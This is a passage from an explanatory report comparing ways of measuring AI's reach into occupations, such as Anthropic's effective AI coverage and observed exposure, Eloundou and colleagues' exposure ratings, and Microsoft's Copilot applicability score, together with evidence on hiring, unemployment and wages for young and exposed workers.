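The measured success rate for a single task statement can be too high if people mostly bring Claude the easier work. Suppose half of an occupation's budgeting work is simple and half is difficult, and Claude succeeds at 80% of the simple jobs and 20% of the difficult ones. Its success rate for all budgeting work would be 50%, but if people bring nine simple jobs for every difficult one, the measured rate is 74%. Effective AI coverage then applies that 74% to all the hours spent on budgeting, including the difficult half that people mostly did not bring to Claude.

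People could also bias the rate downwards by asking Claude only when they are stuck. That seems less common, because Claude judged that users could have done 88% of the Claude.ai tasks without help.

A benchmark avoids this problem by setting the tasks in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives each model a fixed set of software tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Sonnet 4.5 this was about two hours. In Anthropic's data, the 50% point came at about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, although Anthropic extended a trend line to get the 19-hour figure. Part of the difference arises because users choose their own tasks and can break a long job into steps, correcting Claude after each one. The Claude.ai figure also covers many kinds of work besides software.

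Selection also makes effective AI coverage hard to track over time. When a better model comes out, people may bring it harder versions of the same tasks, so Anthropic does not expect success rates to rise reliably with each new model. The score could stay level while Claude does much harder work. The published scores also describe models from November 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and its successors.

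### Success does not mean that Claude replaced working time

Effective AI coverage measures the working time that Claude could take over if it succeeded as often on the job as it does in conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that this is uncertain for tasks such as giving a lecture.

If a teacher lectures for 10 hours of a 40-hour week, and Claude succeeds in 70% of the conversations matched to lecturing, then lecturing adds 17.5 percentage points to the occupation's effective AI coverage. But in those conversations, Claude may have written lecture outlines or explained the material to students who had missed the class. Even if Claude succeeded at every request, the teacher would still lecture for 10 hours a week.

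The measure also leaves out how much time a successful conversation saves. In its 2025 productivity study, Anthropic estimated that Claude cut task time by 84% in the median conversation, but by only 20% for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do this quickly. Radiologists could therefore score high because Claude succeeds at reading scans, even if it saves them little time.

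The researchers also do not subtract the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's output after they leave the chat. Anthropic cites randomised trials of AI tools that found time savings of 14% to 56%, which are smaller than its own estimates, and one trial in which people took longer with AI. Some of those trials tested older models. A clerk who has to compare every entry with the source document may save little time even if Claude makes few errors.

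Anthropic's productivity estimates depend heavily on such assumptions. Multiplying each task's time savings by its success rate reduced the estimated boost to US labour productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with Claude.ai data and 1.0 with API data. Anthropic also tested the assumption that tasks within a job depend on one another, so that slow tasks hold back the rest. Under one version, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points before any adjustment for success. Effective AI coverage does not account for this dependence, because it adds up tasks as if Claude could take over each one separately.

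In a 2026 survey, Anthropic asked people what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Those with at least 15 years of work experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and understanding of the particular situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to add building trust and managing people. These abilities are often part of a task rather than separate entries on O*NET's list, so a success rate for the written part of a task can miss them.

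### Removing the covered tasks

To explore how jobs would change if Claude took over the covered tasks, Anthropic estimated the schooling each task requires and compared each occupation's average before and after removing the covered ones.

O*NET does not list schooling requirements for individual tasks, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict years of schooling from a task's wording, using the education levels of whole occupations. A task gets a high estimate if its wording resembles the tasks of highly educated workers. Legal secretaries, for example, are in an occupation with an education level of 12 years, but the model assigned 17.7 years to their task of searching for laws and court decisions, because lawyers and paralegals do similar work.

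Covered tasks required an estimated 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy. Removing them therefore lowers the average for most occupations, an effect Anthropic calls deskilling.

For travel agents, for example, the model assigned 13.5 years to planning and selling tours and 13.4 to computing travel costs, both covered tasks. It assigned 12.0 years to printing tickets and 11.5 to collecting payments, which are not covered. If these four tasks were the whole job, removing the covered ones would lower the average from 12.6 years to about 11.8.

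Real estate managers move in the opposite direction. They lose routine work, such as maintaining sales records (12.8 years) and comparing rents with market rates (12.6 years), and keep work that requires more judgement or meeting people, such as securing loans and negotiating with architecture firms.

The exercise assumes that Claude takes over every covered task completely. It removes a task with 15 conversations from the job just as it removes one with 60,000, whether or not Claude does the task well. It therefore ignores the success data that effective AI coverage was designed to add. This matters because Claude succeeds less often at complex tasks. On Claude.ai, its success rate was 66% for college-level work and 70% for tasks that need less than a high school education. Anthropic acknowledges that highly skilled workers could become more valuable if someone has to understand and check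 Claude's output.

It also assumes that nothing else about the job changes. A travel agent who no longer plans tours might take on more clients or advise on complicated trips. Anthropic says it is not necessarily predicting deskilling, since the labour market could adjust in ways the exercise leaves out, and better models will change which tasks Claude covers.

Years of schooling are also an imperfect measure of skill. The model gives a low schooling estimate for connecting wires to circuit breakers, an electrician's task that takes considerable expertise. David Autor and Neil Thompson, the economists whose work inspired the exercise, would count it as highly expert.

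In Autor and Thompson's framework, a job that loses its expert tasks becomes open to more people, so wages fall and employment rises. If expertise is measured by schooling, the framework predicts this outcome for travel agents, and higher wages and fewer jobs for real estate managers. But Anthropic also cites Michael Webb's historical evidence, based on patents, that both wages and employment fell in occupations exposed to earlier automation. If AI has the same effect, travel agents would lose jobs as well as pay.

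## How the figure compares with other measures of AI at work

Other published figures for AI at work range from far below 49% to far above it, in large part because they count different things. The 49% is a share of occupations, while other measures count workers, working time or companies. The best-known early estimate is not based on records of AI use.

### What language models could do

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much of the work in O*NET a large language model could speed up. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 separately sorted the work into three groups:

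- Direct exposure: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality.
- Exposure with added software: a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on a language model could.
- No exposure: neither could.

The main measure, which Anthropic later adopted as theoretical exposure, gives full weight to tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up and half weight to those that would also need added software. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are in the first group and four are in the second. Its theoretical exposure is 40%. It would be 20% if only the first group counted, and 60% if all six tasks counted in full.

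On this measure, 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed. That is a share of workers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 57% of occupations that reached the same cut-off in Claude use. Eloundou and colleagues also published shares of occupations, weighting every task equally. These allow a fairer comparison at a 50% cut-off.

| Measure | Share of occupations reaching 50% |
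|---|---|
| Exposure to a chatbot alone | 2.3% |
| Exposure with added software at half weight | 21.6% |
| Exposure with added software at full weight | 47.3% |
| Tasks seen in Claude use, December 2024 | about 11% |

The exposure figures in the table come from the human raters. About half as many occupations reached the cut-off in actual use as on the main exposure measure, which supports Handa and colleagues' view that adoption lagged behind its potential. But nearly five times as many reached it in actual use as on the chatbot-only measure, even though the Claude data came from a chat app. Models had improved since the raters assessed the tasks in early 2023. The standards also differ, because a task appears in Claude's data after 15 conversations, whether or not Claude halves the time the task takes.

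Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when people would adopt the technology, so low use in 2024 does not show that they were wrong. Their ratings have other weaknesses, including that GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same group only about two-thirds of the time. The human raters also knew language models well but were unfamiliar with most of the occupations. The researchers found it curious that barbers received a fairly high exposure rating.

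### Automated and augmentative use

Theoretical exposure does not distinguish between AI that replaces a worker's effort and AI that assists it. Anthropic tries to distinguish the two by how people interact with Claude. It classes use as automated when someone hands over a task with little or no further input. This includes direct instructions, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under Anthropic's January 2026 definition, use is augmentative when the person learns something, works on a task with Claude over several rounds, or gets feedback.

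In the first Economic Index paper, 57% of use was augmentative and 43% automated. Automated use had overtaken augmentative use on Claude.ai by August 2025, but Anthropic found augmentative use ahead again in November, at just over half of conversations. Companies' API use was more heavily automated, at 77% in the September 2025 report, often with Claude taking on the full task (Claims Journal, 2025).

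These labels describe a conversation, and they can be a poor guide to what happens to a job. A lawyer, for example, may hand over a first draft in a single message and then spend the afternoon rewriting it. A feedback loop is also hard to distinguish from working through a task together, since both involve several rounds of requests and changes.

### Observed exposure

In a March 2026 study of the US labour market, Anthropic combined theoretical exposure with its own usage data. The resulting measure, observed exposure, is meant to show how much of the work that language models could speed up already involves automated use of them in professional settings. It addresses several weaknesses of the 49% figure.

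A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings make it feasible, with or without added software, and if Claude's data contain enough work-related use of it. The calculation is then:

- Observed exposure = the sum, over an occupation's tasks, of share of working time × credit for the task
- Credit = 1 for fully automated use, ½ for augmentative use, and 0 if the task does not count

The invented claims clerk from the discussion of effective AI coverage spends 62.5% of the week entering forms. If that task counts, the clerk's observed exposure is 62.5% when its use is fully automated and about 31% when it is augmentative. The site inspector has three tasks in Claude use, which together fill 20% of the week, so the inspector's observed exposure is between 10% and 20%. That is lower than either figure for the clerk, even though the inspector has higher task coverage.

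Fewer than a quarter of data entry keyers' tasks were seen in Claude use, but their observed exposure is 67%, among the highest of any occupation. Computer programmers rank first at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, whose main tasks Anthropic increasingly sees in API traffic. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to count.

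Anthropic also compared observed with theoretical exposure for broad groups of occupations, weighting each occupation by employment. Computer and mathematical occupations had a theoretical exposure of 94% but an observed exposure of only 33%. Theoretical exposure was 90% for office and administrative occupations, and some of these, such as customer service and data entry, are already much closer to their theoretical exposure than computer work is on average.

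Anthropic describes the 33% as the share of computer and mathematical tasks that Claude "covers", which can mislead because augmentative use gets half credit. A score of 33% could mean that qualifying tasks take up a third of working time and all their use is automated, or that they take up two-thirds and all their use is augmentative. The scoring therefore accounts for part of the gap between 33% and 94%, since observed exposure would be only 50% even if programmers used Claude as an assistant for every task.

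The rest of the gap is work that people do not bring to Claude, or do not bring often enough. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. Legal restrictions and the need for particular software or for a person to check the result can all keep a feasible task out of the data. The 2023 ratings still predict fairly well what people bring to Claude. Tasks rated as directly exposed accounted for 68% of use across the first four Economic Index reports, and tasks rated as not exposed accounted for 3%.

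Observed exposure also leaves out that 3%, even when people use Claude for those tasks at work, which is a small problem for the measure. The feasibility test will exclude more real use as models become able to do more of what raters in early 2023 thought impossible. Anthropic acknowledges that the ratings could be updated.

Like the 49%, observed exposure does not reveal the users' occupations and omits other companies' AI.

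### Unemployment and hiring in exposed occupations

Anthropic's economists, named by TechInformed as Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, built the observed exposure measure to look for early signs of job losses. They matched the scores to the Current Population Survey, the monthly US government survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure.

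The gap in unemployment between the two groups had widened only slightly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, by too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic estimates that the method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. It should therefore have detected a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers, from 3% to 6%, but might have missed a rise of half a point.

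Young workers were a partial exception. The unemployment rate of those in exposed occupations was flat, but people aged 22 to 25 had become less likely to start a job in one. Their monthly rate of starting such jobs fell by about half a percentage point, while the rate for unexposed occupations stayed at 2%. The average drop since ChatGPT's release was 14% relative to 2022, and was only just statistically significant. Anthropic found no such drop among older workers. It first published its chart of this result with the labels of the two groups reversed, and TechInformed says it corrected them on 8 March.

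A slowdown in hiring does not necessarily raise unemployment. A graduate who cannot find a first job as a programmer may take another kind of job or go back to university. The government survey also does not record a previous occupation for someone who has never worked.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a larger effect in the records of ADP, the biggest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in AI-exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, which gives some support to Anthropic's decision to weight automated use more heavily.

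McCrory returned to the question in a July 2026 essay. According to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, newer government data had not changed the unemployment finding. McCrory accepted that young people were finding it harder to get exposed jobs but doubted that AI was the only cause, because the US labour market had been cooling since 2022 and slow hiring hurts people at the start of their careers first. That objection is reasonable against a simple before-and-after comparison but weaker against Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who accounted for shocks that affected whole firms and found the same pattern when they left out technology companies. Still, employers in a weak market might cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI.

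The essay contradicted warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As Fortune noted, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Most of the period Amodei gave has not yet passed, and McCrory applied the more reassuring view only to the next 12 months.

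Observed exposure is also weakly related to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower. Theoretical exposure alone shows no such relationship, which suggests that usage data add information beyond ratings of what AI could feasibly do. The result does not confirm that AI will reduce employment in the more exposed occupations, because the projections are themselves forecasts.

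### What Claude users say AI could do

In its June 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic asked what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Respondents chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic used the midpoints to calculate a measure it calls reported exposure.

Reported exposure was consistently higher than observed exposure for the same occupations, though the two rose together. Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap. Few workers do every task on their occupation's list, so AI may be able to do much of one person's job even if it isn't used for most of the listed tasks. The people surveyed also use AI more than most.

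The survey and observed exposure also measure different things. Respondents estimated what AI could do, including work they had never given it, and they could have had any company's AI in mind. Observed exposure counts only tasks people have used Claude for, and gives them half weight when Claude assists. Some gap would therefore probably appear even in a perfectly representative sample.

This sample was far from representative of US workers. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employment, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. People who used Claude in more automated ways reported higher exposure. They may have learned what AI can do by handing it whole tasks, or they may have delegated this way because they already believed it was capable.

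Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year than for the present, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found much lower expectations outside this group. Their question covered a longer period and used a high threshold. Only 5% of US workers thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff.

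### Microsoft's AI applicability score

Microsoft researchers have built the closest equivalent to Anthropic's measures from another company's usage data. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues used about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They also used another 100,000 that people had rated with a thumbs up or down, mainly to check their measures of success. They objected to matching conversations with the tasks of particular occupations.

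GPT-4o compared each conversation with 332 broad work activities from O*NET and could select several. The researchers then calculated an AI applicability score for each occupation by adding up its activities:

- Contribution of an activity = completion rate × scope share × importance to the occupation

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted. The scope share is the proportion in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity with a completion rate of 80%, a scope share of 50% and a weight of 30% adds 0.12 to the score. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of use add nothing. The researchers calculate one score for what users wanted to do and another for what the AI did, then average the two.

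Media and communication workers scored 0.38, computer occupations 0.29, construction trades 0.07, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. These scores are not shares of tasks or working time, and Tomlinson and colleagues warn that their absolute values depend strongly on the 0.05% threshold. They chose that threshold to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered, which makes the scores useful for ranking occupations. The number of occupations scoring at least 0.25 can't be meaningfully compared with the 49% figure.

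In one odd ranking, baggage porters, bellhops and concierges scored 0.30, slightly above computer occupations. Much of their work involves giving people information, which chatbots do constantly, but they also carry bags. The score adjusts for physical tasks only when it measures what the AI did, and broad activities such as responding to customers can look alike across very different jobs.

Even so, the score correlates fairly well with theoretical exposure (0.73 when occupations are weighted by employment). The two measures come from different methods and largely different evidence, so their agreement is a good sign that both identify the kinds of work for which language models are useful. The correlation is weak evidence of how much workers use them.

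Tomlinson and colleagues also found that applicability rose during the nine months, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of work. At the start, 20 kinds of user goal accounted for three-quarters of activity, and by the end 28 did. They think this probably reflects changes in who was using Copilot, because another analysis of the same period found that individual users narrowed their range over time. New users could also account for some of the rise in Anthropic's figure from 36% to 49%.

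A Microsoft follow-up, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of the confusion between work and personal use by analysing about 5.5 million sessions with M365 Copilot Chat, which people use almost entirely for work. Looking for information remained common, but use was shifting towards writing and communication. Some kinds of use appeared across many jobs, while others were specific to a few. Personal use therefore doesn't fully explain the breadth of AI use, although this study, too, covers one company's product.

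### Surveys of workers and companies

Surveys can include people who use any AI product, or none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which 46% of US respondents over 18 used language models at work by June or July 2025. That share is close to Anthropic's 49%, but it counts people rather than occupations. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email can count as a user at work, while an occupation counts toward Anthropic's figure only if at least a quarter of its tasks appear in the data.

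The share of US firms that use AI in their business is lower, at about a fifth, according to 新智元's account of McCrory's essay. This can be true even if nearly half of workers use AI, because large firms employ many people but count once each, and employees may use a chatbot that their company has never adopted. The person answering for a large company may also not know much about its AI use.

Sacher and colleagues also asked how much time AI saves on tasks to which it is well suited. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. That is a larger saving than the halving that theoretical exposure requires, but it applies to those tasks and not to a worker's whole job.

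The table sets the measures side by side. The results are the latest for each measure, although some are now several years old.

| Measure | What it counts | Data source | Weighting | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 49% figure | Occupations | Claude.ai conversations from several samples | All tasks and all occupations equal | 49% have at least a quarter of their tasks covered (March 2026) |
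| Theoretical exposure | Tasks, grouped by occupation | Ratings by people and GPT-4 | Half weight for tasks that need added software | 80% of US workers are in occupations at least 10% exposed (2023) |
| Observed exposure | Working time, by occupation | Claude use at work, plus the 2023 ratings | Half weight for augmentative use | 75% for programmers, zero for 30% of workers (March 2026) |
| Reported exposure | Claude users' estimates | Survey linked to Claude use | Midpoint of the band each person chose | Above observed exposure (June 2026) |
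| AI applicability score | Work activities, by occupation | Bing Copilot conversations | Completion, scope and importance | 0.38 for media workers, 0.29 for computer occupations (2024 data) |
| Use at work | People | US survey | None given | 46% (mid-2025) |
| Use by companies | Firms | Figure cited by McCrory | None given | About a fifth (July 2026) |

### Whether use changes jobs

An occupation can score highly on any of these measures without a change in its pay or employment. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, looked for such changes in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared pay and employment from 2015 to 2025 in occupations with high and low scores in Anthropic's data. They found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from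 AI by holding down pay.

The details make that explanation less convincing, though still possible. The effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and absent among top earners. Anthropic, however, found that workers with high observed exposure earned 47% more on average than those with none. Low-wage pay had also grown unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed. If that slowdown was sharper in some occupations than in others, it could look like an effect of AI.

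Employers can explain why they changed their plans, which wage data cannot show. In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) reports on Anthropic's November 2026 interview study of 58 companies in the United States, including start-ups, manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. Most said AI's main value was in getting more done rather than cutting costs.

Two-thirds of the companies nevertheless said they were hiring less because of AI (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. At one company, an AI agent took over comparing documents with the approval rules, and the company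 cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Executives at another can now question its databases through AI, so it saw no need for junior analysts.

Many companies had also cut back on contractors, especially those overseas. US employment data would miss much of that, just as the unemployment rate can miss graduates who were never hired.

Faisal notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the whole economy, and Neely points out that a vendor was interviewing its own customers. Managers may also find it easier to attribute a hiring freeze to AI than to admit that sales are weak. But the interviews fit the payroll and survey evidence on young workers better than they fit mass layoffs or no effect.

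Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to the report's figures, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of staff in technical departments since early 2025.

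Anthropic may have hired as many juniors as before, even though their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Token Runner says that the company had tripled in size and was hiring more technical staff than before. If technical hiring also tripled, the number of juniors hired would have stayed the same, and all the growth would have gone to experienced people. Most companies are not growing nearly that fast, so the same fall in the junior share would mean far fewer first jobs there.
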